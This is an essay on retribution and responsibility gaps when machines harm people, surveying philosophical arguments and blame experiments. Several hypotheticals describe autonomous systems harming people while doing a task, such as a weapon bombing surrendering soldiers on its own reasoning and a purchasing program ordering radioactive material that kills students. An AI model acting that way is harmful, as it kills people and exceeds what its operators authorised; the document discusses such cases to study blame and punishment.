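# Public Demand for Retribution and the Use of Machines to Coerce and Punish

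## Retribution, and the argument that machines leave no one to punish

Retribution is harm that someone imposes on a wrongdoer because the wrongdoer deserves it, regardless of the consequences. It is one of the oldest reasons for punishing people. Armies, police forces, government offices and courts now have machines do some of the work of using force and imposing penalties, and since the early 2000s some philosophers and lawyers have argued that retribution makes this a problem. It is hard to say who deserves to suffer when a machine does wrong, and it is not obvious that a machine can give a human wrongdoer what he deserves. Whether ordinary people feel either difficulty strongly enough to keep machines out of such work is a separate, empirical question.

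Suppose a police robot enters a building to find a gunman, mistakes a tenant on the stairs for him, and kills her. Nobody told it to shoot her. The officers who sent it in followed their rules, and the manufacturer had tested it carefully. Her family want to know who did this and what will happen to that person.

Suppose a jury has rightly convicted a man of murder. A machine gives him the same sentence a careful judge would have chosen, and carries it out. The victim's brother may still feel cheated, because he wanted a person to face the murderer, tell him what he had done and punish him for it.

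The family wants a culprit, someone who deserves the blame and the punishment for harm a machine has done. The brother already has a culprit and wants a human punisher, a person who will decide or deliver the punishment. A remedy for one demand can be useless for the other. A police chief who resigns and stands trial over the robot might satisfy the family, but no one's resignation would help the brother.

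The cases also differ in how much they can reveal about people's motives. The robot killed the wrong person, so people who turn against it afterwards may only be objecting to that mistake. The sentencing case involves no error, so an objection there must have another cause, though not necessarily a desire for retribution. The brother might think that a convicted man has a right to a human judge, which is concern for the murderer rather than a wish to see him suffer.

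### What punishment is for

Suppose a court sends a burglar to prison for two years. A retributivist would say that he deserves it and that two years fits the wrong. Someone who believes in deterrence would say that the sentence will discourage him and others from burglary. The argument from incapacitation is that he cannot burgle houses while he is in prison, and the argument from reform rests on the hope that he will come out less inclined to do so. These last three justifications depend on results, so if prison turned out to have no effect on crime, they would give no reason to send him there, but the retributivist's reason would still apply.

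Retributivism also limits punishment. If people should suffer what they deserve, then nobody should suffer more than that, and the innocent should not suffer at all. The wish for retribution can therefore conflict with the theory, because people eager to find a culprit may settle for the wrong one.

In *The Problem of Punishment* (2008), the philosopher David Boonin defines punishment as authorised, intentional harm that expresses disapproval and responds to an offence. This definition excludes a vigilante's beating, which is not authorised; a quarantine, which does not express disapproval; and the distress of a prisoner's children, which no court intends.

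A machine could supply several of these elements. It can cause harm, its makers can set it to do so only after a conviction, and a legislature can authorise it. It is more doubtful that a machine can intend the harm, although one could attribute the intention to the people who wrote its rules, just as the intention behind a time lock belongs to whoever set it. Disapproval is the hardest to supply, and whether to use AI in criminal sentencing depends largely on whether a machine can condemn anyone. The definition is also hard to apply when the machine is the one being punished, because it is unclear that anything a court did to a robot would harm it.

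### Do people punish because of desert?

The evidence is that preventing crime is not the main reason people want punishment. If it were, they would have little reason to care whether a person or a machine delivered it. Asking people why they punish does not work well, since they tend to agree with every respectable reason they are given. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, therefore varied the crime and looked at how the sentence changed.

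In their first experiment, 336 Princeton students read a short account of a deliberate crime and rated how severely to punish it on a scale from 1 to 7. Some read about an employee who had embezzled from his company, and others about a man who had illegally dumped toxic waste to raise his profits. Separately, the researchers told some students that such crimes are easy to detect and others that they are very hard to detect. Someone who punishes by desert should base the sentence on the crime and ignore the odds of detection, while someone who punishes to deter should be harsher when detection is unlikely, because a crime that people usually get away with needs a heavier penalty to discourage it. Other versions of the study varied the embezzler's motive (he gave the money to underpaid workers overseas, or spent it on luxuries and gambling debts) and how much publicity the sentence would receive.

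The worse crime raised the average sentence severity from 4.1 to 5.4, or from several months in prison to slightly more than a year. The deterrence details changed it by about a tenth of a point, no more than would be expected by chance. Once the researchers controlled for how serious and how outrageous the students found each crime, the type of crime explained no further difference in the sentences. In a later experiment in the same paper, participants said they strongly preferred deterrence but still sentenced by desert. In *On Justifying Punishment*, Carlsmith (2008) found a similar mismatch in nationally representative samples, where people supported deterrence-based laws in the abstract but rejected their consequences.

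Incapacitation explained people's sentences no better than deterrence did, with one exception. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson, 2000) varied how serious an offence was and how likely the offender was to do it again. People gave harsher sentences for more serious offences, but did not adjust them for the risk of reoffending. The exception was a man whose violence was caused by a brain tumour. People stopped sentencing by desert in his case and wanted only to keep him from hurting anyone else.

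That exception is a problem for anyone who applies these experiments directly to robots. A machine that kills because of something in its software seems more like the man with the tumour than the embezzler, and people might just want someone to switch it off. The experiments also start with a known culprit, so they show how people punish a culprit but not whether they look for one. Work by the psychologist Mark Alicke, which Carlsmith and colleagues recount, offers a little evidence on whether they do. His participants were more willing to blame a driver for a crash, rather than an oil slick or a blind junction, if the driver had been on an immoral errand. People do seem to favour the blameworthy cause when they have several to choose from, but this doesn't show that they will insist on one when there is none.

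### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any human responsible for it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term and argues that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between courses of action. This rule works well enough for ordinary machines. If a candle burns down a house while the owner is using it normally, the owner is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the owner had no control over explosions when using the candle in the accepted way.

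Machines that learn disrupt the usual way of assigning blame. Matthias imagined a Mars vehicle that steers using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and records of how difficult each crossing was. It falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can fairly reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle gathered the misleading data itself after landing. In his more domestic examples, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting, and a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child.

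Matthias thought the loss of control came from how engineers build such systems. People write every line of a conventional program, and a programmer can find and correct a mistake. A neural network's behaviour depends on a large table of numerical weights that nobody can read directly. Reinforcement learning reduces control further, because the system learns by trial and error while in use, and its designer has to permit the errors it learns from. Matthias did not expect society to give up these machines, so he concluded that morality and law would have to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

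A weakness in the argument is that a lift maker can predict that the lift will strand somebody, even if she may be unable to predict which passenger. Matthias allows in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising the dangers, but calls this a different point. It may be the main point for the family of someone killed by a machine, who are unlikely to care whether the company could have foreseen that particular death if it knew the product would sometimes kill.

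Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. His example is an autonomous weapon, which once activated selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and are plainly trying to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the weapon did not malfunction but acted on reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it when the weapon made the decision.

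Sparrow thinks it is fair to blame the programmer, the obvious candidate, only if she was negligent, and she may not have been. She may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk. A system that learns from experience can also make choices that she neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming her for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

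The next candidate for punishment is the officer who ordered the weapon into action. Armies favor this answer because they treat artillery the same way, holding whoever ordered the fire responsible even when shells land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts the comparison for the weapons that existed when he wrote. He thinks it fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what happens without determining it, and past some point the officer is being punished for a decision the officer did not make.

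The remaining candidate for punishment is the machine itself. Sparrow grants that locking up, damaging or destroying it might satisfy a psychological need for revenge, but he denies that this would be punishment. In his view, the punished party must suffer in a way that other people find morally compelling. If the machine turned out to be innocent, its punishers would have to feel that they had wronged it. But a machine that could suffer like that would defeat the purpose for which armies want robots, which is to fight without risking soldiers, because its death would be worth grieving too.

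Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but understand too little to deserve punishment for what they do. He argues that a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, because the enemy's life is worth at least that much and because his relatives are entitled to know who killed him and why. He concludes that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can fairly answer for what it does.

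Sparrow accepted that requiring a person to approve each use of force would avoid the problem for a while. He did not expect this to last, because the pace of combat keeps rising and an enemy can attack the communication links that human approval depends on. He also noted that approval can be a formality. If a pilot fires because a computer has wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile, the pilot has made the final decision, but it is not clear how much of the blame is his.

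Sparrow's argument depends heavily on a strong notion of autonomy, in which a weapon acts from something like its own beliefs and values. A weapon can be unpredictable without meeting that standard, and the comparison with artillery is then much stronger. The prohibition is also a claim about what is right, and Sparrow does not try to show that it describes what voters or soldiers will tolerate.

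### Danaher's retribution gap

In 2016 the legal scholar John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, built an argument on what people actually want. He was not much troubled about compensation. If a robot injures someone and nobody was careless, the law can make its manufacturer pay regardless of fault, or an insurance fund can pay. Money from a blameless party is still money. Punishment of a blameless party does not give people what they were after, so this gap is harder to fill. He calls the mismatch between people's wish to punish someone for harm done by a robot and the absence of anyone who deserves it the retribution gap. In outline, the argument runs:

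1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people look to blame and punish that agent or someone who answers for it, and many philosophers think they are right to.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more outcomes of this kind.
3. So people will look to punish robots, or the people who make and program them.
4. Neither the robots nor those people will be appropriate targets.
5. If people are looking for an appropriate target and none exists, there is a retribution gap.
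6. So the spread of robots will open a retribution gap.

Danaher offers several kinds of evidence for the first premise. People readily see agency behind events, even where there is none. They will accept some loss themselves to punish those who break a group's norms, and punishing activates the brain's reward circuits. They also punish according to what they think the wrongdoer deserves, a claim for which Danaher relies on research by Carlsmith and Darley. As noted earlier, that research strongly supports the claim that people punish deliberate wrongdoers in this way, but gives much weaker support to the claim that they will look for a wrongdoer behind a software failure.

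The second premise needs little defense. Even if robots are safer than people, many robots doing many jobs will hurt somebody, and Danaher mentions a robot that killed a worker in a German car plant in 2015. The third step follows from the first two.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Danaher argues that robots probably lack the beliefs and intentions that blame requires, and that people seldom find it satisfying to punish something so unlike a person. After the 2008 financial crisis, the public wanted individual bankers to suffer and was not content with fines on banks. A robot's independence may also break the link between the harm and the robot's programmers and manufacturers. Any link that remains may be too weak to justify blame that matches the gravity of the harm, especially when a large team built the robot and each member played a small part. Danaher accepts that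 blaming the makers will sometimes be right, but says it will get harder as robots become more autonomous.

A committed retributivist could reject the fifth premise, even though it looks like a definition. If nobody deserves punishment, then nobody is escaping punishment they deserve, and there is no gap in justice. Danaher accepts this. The gap he describes is between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves, and it matters because of what people may do when they cannot get what they want.

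He draws three consequences. The first is scapegoating. People may punish someone who does not deserve it, or others may exploit their wish to punish. Events in Arizona may be an example. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, and afterwards people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. The vans belonged to Waymo, which had no part in her death. Nobody has established that the attackers wanted revenge for her.

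Danaher's second consequence concerns the rule of law. On one theory of criminal justice, people obey and trust the law partly because it matches their sense of who deserves what, and a legal system that keeps finding no one to blame may lose that trust or even push people towards vigilantism. He sees the third consequence as an opportunity for reformers who would rather base punishment on reducing harm, since they may get a better hearing if people seeking retribution keep finding no one who deserves it.

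None of the three is that people will refuse to use robots. Danaher says explicitly that he is not objecting to robots, and he sets military cases aside. He also excludes remotely operated drones, because a human operator decides on the attacks and can be blamed for them. His argument therefore predicts anger after a machine has done harm, but not whether people who expect that anger will keep the machine out of service. It also does not apply to the brother in the sentencing case, who already has a culprit who deserves punishment.

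### Can someone fill the gap?

One reply is that the desire for retribution should not be trusted. Anger at wrongdoers may well have evolved because it led our ancestors to punish them, which discouraged further wrongs. But angry people feel that wrongdoers should suffer whatever the results, and the origin of this feeling gives no reason to think it is correct. If so, people could learn to restrain the desire. They might rehearse the thought that retribution is the wrong response when a robot has hurt someone and nobody is to blame, much as some psychologists advise people to practise countering their own racial biases.

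This is sensible moral advice, at least when there truly is no culprit. However, the same reasoning would also discredit the feeling that a human murderer deserves to suffer. It also doesn't resolve the political question. Few voters will have practised the exercise, and a government that deploys a robot has to deal with the public's anger whether or not that anger is justified.

A more practical reply is that somebody chose to deploy the machine and can fairly be blamed for what it does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. Danaher considers a similar rule for companies, under which senior managers would answer for their robots as commanders answer for troops. The rule would give managers a reason to be careful and fair warning of what they were taking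 on. He doubts it because of the trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general executed in 1946 for atrocities by his troops in the Philippines. Communications had broken down and Yamashita allegedly did not know what the troops were doing, and many people have thought the verdict unjust. A strict rule risks more such verdicts, while a lenient one would excuse the commander and again leave no one to punish.

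Criminal law already has options between strict blame and none, and Abbott and Sarch (2019) describe several in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*. Someone who deliberately uses an AI system to kill is guilty of murder, as they would be with any other tool. A developer or user who sees a substantial and unjustified risk that the system will kill, and goes ahead, can be guilty of reckless homicide, and one who should have seen the risk can be guilty of a lesser homicide. Even unforeseeable harm can be punished if it results from a crime. Under the felony murder rule, a burglar whose victim dies of fright can be guilty of murder, and Abbott and Sarch suggest a comparable offence for hackers whose AI steals money and unexpectedly brings down a power grid.

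They call the remaining cases Hard AI Crimes, and their example shows how unusual such a case would be. A university uses a program to buy class materials for new students. The program learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material on the dark web and has it sent to student housing, and students die. The programmers and the university had all taken reasonable care. Cases like this could happen, but most of the harm that machines do will probably involve somebody who skipped a precaution, ignored a warning or sent the machine where it should not have gone. The responsibility gap therefore looks much narrower than Matthias and Sparrow suggested.

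The retribution gap shrinks somewhat less. Suppose an officer carelessly deploys a weapon that kills forty people trying to surrender. He deserves punishment for carelessness, but the relatives may want the punishment they would want for a man who had shot the forty himself, and nobody involved deserves that. This is the thin link that Danaher describes, and no improvement in tracing fault removes it.

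The law could also name the responsible person in advance. In 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder of research, suggested that it should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot, according to the law firm Fieldfisher's *Ethical artificial intelligence*. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose a bargain in which a person takes a prestigious office and in return agrees beforehand to answer for what an autonomous machine does, even though nothing except the agreement connects him to its acts.

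If someone is named as responsible for the machine, the dead tenant's family would know whom to question, and the named person would have good reason to insist on testing. It is less clear that this satisfies retribution. Agreeing to take the blame is not wrongdoing, and punishing someone for it looks like scapegoating, even with his consent. Abbott and Sarch make much the same objection to holding developers criminally liable without fault, which they say punishes the innocent. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law as it applies to people, together with wider civil liability. Naming a person fits that approach best if the role carries real duties, such as monitoring the machine and stopping it when it goes wrong, because he can then be at fault for neglecting them. If he fulfilled those duties and the machine killed someone anyway, he is no more to blame than anyone else.

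Sparrow dismissed the option of punishing the machine itself, but The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends it, or at least defends doing to the machine the kind of thing that courts do to people. The essay suggests that future military robots could have "machine guilt", a painless internal state that leads them to change their behaviour when people blame them. Disabling such a robot could then express condemnation and teach it and other robots something. If people still felt cheated because the robot had not been hurt, the essay treats that as a fault in their desires. *Forms of robot liability* reports that many people like the idea of punishing robots, even though they doubt that it would achieve what punishment normally achieves. Danaher warned that if people will accept a robot as the culprit, companies have a reason to build robots that draw blame away from them.

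All these replies concern who should suffer for a machine's wrong, such as a commander who accepts blame or a robot built to feel guilt. They offer nothing to someone who wants a human being to do the punishing.

### When retribution would limit the use of machines

Even if a retribution gap exists, it would keep machines out of use only if three other things were true, and philosophical argument cannot establish any of them.

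The use of a machine would trouble people only if they noticed that no human acted. They can easily notice this in an imagined case, because the description includes it. In real life, the public usually hears about a missile strike as something an army or a president did, and a fine arrives on official letterhead. If people believe that the general or the agency acted, they have both a culprit and a human punisher.

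For the argument to hold, noticing that a machine leaves no one to punish would have to lower people's support for using it, and retribution would have to be the reason. Fear of error is the main rival explanation, and it predicts many of the same survey answers. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to describe a machine that makes no more mistakes than a person does and see whether people still prefer the person. If retribution is the reason, that preference should also be stronger among people high in retributiveness, meaning those who believe most firmly that wrongdoers should suffer in return. But retribution could well make people more willing to use machines, since someone who badly wants an enemy dead may not care what kills him, and may be glad of a weapon that does it without risk to his own side.

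Finally, leaders would have to act on the public's disapproval, or the machine would stay in service. A minister, a general, a police chief or a court would have to reject the machine, withdraw it or put a person back in charge of it, either because they shared the public's feeling or because they feared it.

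## Experiments in which people blame and punish machines

Danaher's argument depends on the claims that people will look for someone to punish after a robot does harm and that punishing the robot would not satisfy them. Either claim could be false. People might treat the harm as they would a landslide and not want to punish anyone, or they might blame the robot and be satisfied with punishing it. Psychologists have tested both claims, mostly by having people read a short story online about a harm and asking them who was to blame.

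### Punishing something that cannot suffer

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 3,315 US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read about a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human. The story described this agent as either completely autonomous or supervised by a human. Participants then rated how responsible the agent was, how much they wanted to punish it and how aware it had been of its actions, on four-point scales from 0 to 3.

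The average punishment score was 1.42 for machines and 2.41 for humans. Responsibility scores were similar, at 1.48 for machines and 2.34 for humans. Yet participants thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done (0.54, compared with 1.92 for humans). Participants treated robots and programs almost alike, and were slightly harsher on autonomous machines than on supervised ones.

The average of 1.42 probably describes few participants. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread, was 1.28. It would have been only 1.12 if participants had spread their answers evenly across the four options, so the answers must have clustered towards the two ends. Many people wanted no punishment for the machine, and many others wanted a lot.

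Participants who were going to read about a machine had first answered general questions about punishing machines. Their average answers, on a scale from −2 (firmly against) to 2 (firmly in favour), were as follows.

| Question | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Would punishing the machine achieve retribution? | −0.89 |
| Would it deter the machine from future offences? | −0.75 |
| Would it reform the machine? | 0.55 |
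| Should machines be able to hold assets? | −0.96 |
| Should machines have some physical independence? | −0.55 |

The last two questions concern what a court would need to punish a machine. A court cannot take money from something that owns nothing, and it is hard to imagine imprisoning something that has no freedom. So people wanted to punish machines, expected the punishment to fail as retribution, and would not give machines the property and freedom that would make punishment possible. A smaller study by the same researchers, with 244 people chosen to match the US population, gave similar results.

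In Lima and colleagues' study, people who thought a machine could learn from punishment were no keener to punish it than anyone else (a correlation of −0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This is evidence against the paper's suggestion that people may want reform, the only one of the three purposes that participants thought punishment could achieve. People who thought punishment would achieve retribution were somewhat keener to punish (0.28), as were those who thought it would deter (0.34). The apparent contradiction is therefore partly a difference between participants, since those who wanted to punish machines tended to be less sceptical that punishment would achieve these aims. But these correlations are weak, and many participants wanted a punishment that they expected to achieve neither.

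Participants may instead have wanted to teach people that the act was wrong, a purpose that Lima and colleagues mention for punishing an AI. Or they may have used the scale simply to express disapproval. The questionnaire did not ask what the punishment should be, so someone who wanted a hospital to switch off a dangerous program could reasonably have ticked the same box as someone who wanted revenge on it.

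Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (2026), studied what psychologists call justice satisfaction, which is how far people feel that justice has been done after a punishment, rather than whether they expect beforehand that it will work. In their pilot study, people regarded machines as capable of wrongdoing and punished them accordingly. In Study 1, people who punished a machine felt less justice satisfaction than people who punished a human. This result is close to what Danaher predicted and supports him more directly than any evidence he had in 2016.

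However, Studies 2 and 3 reproduced only some of the earlier findings. Eng and Yam conclude that punishing machines "does not consistently restore a sense of justice" in the way that punishing humans does, which leaves open the possibility that it sometimes satisfies people.

Study 4 tested two explanations for the missing satisfaction. The first is that punishment communicates a message, which a machine cannot take in. *Get the Message*, by Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer, provides independent evidence that the message matters between people. In its three studies, victims were more satisfied with a punishment when the offender showed that he had understood what it was for. The second explanation is retribution, meaning that punishment satisfies people because the wrongdoer suffers, and a machine does not suffer.

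The two explanations have different consequences for attempts to close the retribution gap by redesigning robots. If communication matters rather than suffering, a robot that acknowledged its wrong and changed its behaviour might satisfy people without feeling anything, much as the proposal for "machine guilt" supposes. If suffering is necessary, an apology would be useless, and people would be satisfied only if they believed the robot could be hurt. Eng and Yam's summary of their results favours neither explanation, so designers cannot safely rely on either.

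Eng and Yam also ran a supplemental study on whether people who are dissatisfied after punishing a machine take out their aggression on human bystanders. This tests Danaher's worry about scapegoating, as well as one possible reading of the attacks on Waymo's vans in Arizona. Eng and Yam do not include displaced aggression among their main conclusions. Scapegoating out of frustration with a machine remains plausible but has not been demonstrated experimentally.

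### Blame for killing in war

Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers into an experiment. They had 307 participants in the US, Japan and Germany read the story in their own languages. In it, a General Smith sends a combat aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and on the way its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. For some participants the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and for others it was EMEX2, an AI system that makes its own decisions. Everyone then rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general on a scale from 1 to 7.

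Ordinary people did not reason as Sparrow does, or they would have given both EMEX2 and the general low scores. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one by 0.89 standard deviations, a large difference, but its average score was still above the midpoint of the scale in the US and Germany, and around the midpoint in Japan. They also held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, by 0.65 standard deviations. When Kneer and Christen averaged the scores of pilot and general, the result was almost the same whether the pilot was human or AI.

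Kneer and Christen see the steady total of responsibility as a sign of strong retributive inclinations. That interpretation goes beyond their data, because they asked participants about moral responsibility and never about punishment. A participant could hold General Smith responsible and want an inquiry and an apology rather than punishment. The result does show that when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, people still assign responsibility, and they divide it among the people involved and the weapon itself.

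The study also shows a limit to what a commander can do to satisfy the dead soldiers' relatives. Participants held the general who sent the AI less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bombs himself, so the relatives would have someone to blame, but someone seen as less culpable than the pilot.

Nobody in that story had a good reason to drop the bombs, and public reaction is harder to predict when many people approve of the killing. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, adapts a story from the film *Eye in the Sky*. The military discovers terrorists preparing a suicide bombing. A missile would stop them, but a child has entered the blast area. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike, and a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then decides whether to launch the missile or cancel. In the first of three studies, each of the 720 participants read about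 one decision by one of these agents.

Most participants thought the missile should be launched. In the second and third studies, with 549 and 556 people, the researchers asked what the agent should do before revealing what it did. Similar shares of participants said that the human pilot (83%), the AI (83%) and the drone (80%) should launch. There was no sign that they wanted machines to follow different moral rules from people.

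Participants did judge the human's and the machines' decisions differently afterwards. In the first study, 26% thought it morally wrong for the human pilot to cancel and 15% thought it wrong for him to launch, while 20% thought it wrong for the machines to cancel and 28% thought it wrong for them to launch. When participants rated blame from 0 to 100, they blamed the human pilot considerably more for cancelling than for launching, and the difference was smaller for the machines.

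Malle and colleagues think the chain of command explains this. A pilot who launches is doing what his superiors approved, which gives him an excuse if the child dies, while a pilot who cancels is going against them. People may not see a machine as part of the hierarchy in the same way, so they don't excuse it for launching or hold it against the machine when it cancels. To test this, the researchers wrote a version in which the pilot checks with his commanders and they leave the decision entirely to him. The ordinary pilot had received over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, and the difference fell to 8.5 points for the pilot with full authority. In another version they called the drone "autonomous" only once, and participants blamed it in much the same way as the human. Both results fit the explanation, but the differences are small, and the one for the pilot with full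 authority could be due to chance.

The low level of objection matters more for the retribution gap than the differences between agents. Only about a fifth of the participants thought the decision they read about was wrong, although half of the decisions put a child's life at risk. People look for a culprit when they believe someone has done wrong, and a public that supports a strike may not believe anyone has. An autonomous weapon that kills a child while stopping a suicide bomber may leave much less unsatisfied anger than one that bombs prisoners.

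The blame figures also leave out many participants. Malle and colleagues asked people to explain their judgments, and removed those who rejected the idea that a machine can be a moral agent, with comments such as "it's a machine". In the first study, they removed 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. Most of those removed had given the machine little or no blame. Removing them is reasonable if the aim is to learn how people judge a machine once they accept it as a moral agent. But a defence minister who wants to know how the public will react needs to count them too. Participants were similarly split in the survey by Lima and colleagues, where many wanted no punishment for the machine at all.

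Experience of the military may also change the answer. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019), in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gave a story to 239 soldiers and civilian staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence and to 294 members of the public on Mechanical Turk. In the story, a drone is protecting a supply convoy near Mosul, Iraq. It detects a vehicle approaching at high speed with four people and what look like large weapons inside, and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. The drone attacks and kills all four, along with five children playing near the road. A human operates the drone in one version of the story. The drone is autonomous in the other two, one of which adds that it weighs the pros and cons of several options before deciding to attack.

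Participants rated their agreement with the statement "The drone is to blame for the action" from 0 to 100. Members of the public gave an average of 29 for the human-operated drone and about 50 for each of the two autonomous drones. Defence staff blamed the autonomous drones less than the human-operated one, with averages of 15 and 18 compared with 23.

The statement is a poor measure of blame when a human operates the drone. Some participants may have taken "the drone" to mean the aircraft, which would be a strange thing to blame, and others the operator. The two groups also differed in more than their jobs, since one was Dutch and the other was recruited through a website for paid tasks. The opposite results are therefore only weak evidence that soldiers and civilians assign blame differently.

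The defence staff trusted the autonomous drone less than the human-operated one (30 against 41), worried about it more, thought it showed less respect for human dignity and supported it less. Yet they also blamed it less when children died, so greater blame does not explain their dislike of autonomous weapons. They may still have wanted a human to blame, but the survey had no question about the operator or the commander that would show this.

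### What the word "robot" does

The stories about EMEX2 and the deliberating drone describe machines that consider their options and choose. But most people whom robots have hurt so far were in factories, where the machine was following its routine. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, therefore wrote stories about ordinary accidents and changed only what the machine was called. In one, a metal rod impales a car worker's shoulder while he is repairing a conveyor belt. Some participants read that "an autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and others that "a fabrication machine" was.

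In the first experiment, 145 people each read eight stories, drawn from 24 settings, about accidents involving a "robot" or a "machine". On a seven-point scale, they blamed the "robot" 0.29 points more than the "machine" for the same accident. In a second experiment, with 143 people, the difference was 0.35 points. Participants also credited the robot with slightly more agency, meaning abilities such as planning and self-control, and this accounted for about half of the extra blame. They rated both robots and machines close to zero on capacity for feelings.

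This fits poorly with a purely retributive account of the blame. If people blamed robots because they wanted them to suffer, they would presumably imagine that robots can suffer, at least a little. Instead, they seem to blame whatever looks as if it could have acted differently.

In the third experiment, 282 people read about a two-legged armed robot that accompanies soldiers on a raid to capture or kill a terrorist. In circumstances that are not fully clear, the robot fires its machine gun, and the soldiers find two dead men and a wounded girl, who later dies. Half the participants read that the robot had advanced sensors and needed little human oversight, and the other half read that it was more basic. The first group gave the robot a blame score of 3.53 out of 7, and the second group gave it 2.95.

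Both scores are below the midpoint of 4, so on average people rejected the idea that the robot was to blame for the girl's death. Kneer and Christen's American and German participants rated the AI pilot's responsibility above the midpoint. Much of this difference is probably due to the stories, since EMEX2 chose to bomb people who were surrendering, while the robot on the raid may have malfunctioned. People seem to blame a machine much less when it isn't clear that it decided to do wrong.

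### Where the blame goes

A robot can shield its makers, as Danaher feared, only if it absorbs blame that people would otherwise direct at humans.

In Dawtry and Callan's experiments, people who blamed the robot did not blame the humans any less. Participants in the first experiment also judged a manager whose job was to keep the workers safe, and they blamed the manager equally whether a "robot" or a "machine" had caused the injury. In the story of the raid, the officer who ordered the robot in scored 5.0 for blame in both versions. The technician who deployed it scored 4.7 with the advanced robot and 4.9 with the basic one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants always blamed the humans more than the robot.

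A research team asked almost 5,000 people about accidents in semi-automated cars in which the human and the machine shared the driving and both made mistakes. Respondents put more of the blame on the human, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*.

Other experiments do show blame shifting from the people who use machines to the companies that make them. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) that people blamed soldiers less when they had handed their duties to autonomous robots than when they did the harm themselves. The less the soldier had to do with the harm, or the less he knew about the programming that led to it, the more people blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives. The result was the same whether participants divided a fixed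 total of blame, which forces them to take blame from one party to give it to another, or rated each party separately.

These findings are compatible. Dawtry and Callan changed the description of the machine but not the manager's duties, so participants had no new reason to excuse him. McManus and colleagues changed what the human had done. A soldier who fires a rifle does something different from a soldier who sends a robot, and it would be strange if people blamed them equally. The survey by Lima and colleagues also fits this explanation. When the machine was completely autonomous, participants blamed a supervisor less than when he was supposed to be supervising it, and they blamed everyone else connected with the machine more.

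In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people in total. The studies used stories from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to a harm. Participants mainly blamed whichever of them had broken a rule. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. It made no difference which was the human and which was the machine. On this evidence, a doctor who works with a reckless AI can expect to escape some blame, but no more than if she had worked with a reckless colleague.

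The evidence is less settled on whether a boss gains by delegating to a machine instead of a person. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl in which superiors escaped more punishment by delegating a task to a machine than by delegating it to a human. They describe their own findings as consistent with it, because the general who sent the AI pilot received less blame than a human pilot did. But the earlier experiment compared superiors with each other, and on that comparison Kneer and Christen found the reverse, since a general who sent an AI was judged more harshly than one who sent a human. The studies also differ in that Feier and colleagues studied punishment for a task that went wrong, while Kneer and Christen studied responsibility for a war crime, which is more serious.

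People also take advice from machines while making the decision themselves. In a 2025 experiment, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra let evaluators use real money to punish real people who had behaved selfishly. Some of those people had received advice from an AI or a human, and others had received none. Evaluators were more lenient towards people who had been advised to be selfish, and harsher towards people who had ignored advice to be generous. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human did not affect the punishment, but evaluators held people somewhat more responsible for selfishness after AI advice than after human advice.

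This result bears on rules that require a person to approve each use of force. An officer who approves a target suggested by a computer is closer to the person taking advice than to the general who sent EMEX2. If people respond to the use of force as they did to selfishness in a money game, the public would still be willing to punish the officer, and about as much as if a human analyst had suggested the target. That would not show that the officer deserved it, since approval can be a formality, as Sparrow pointed out.

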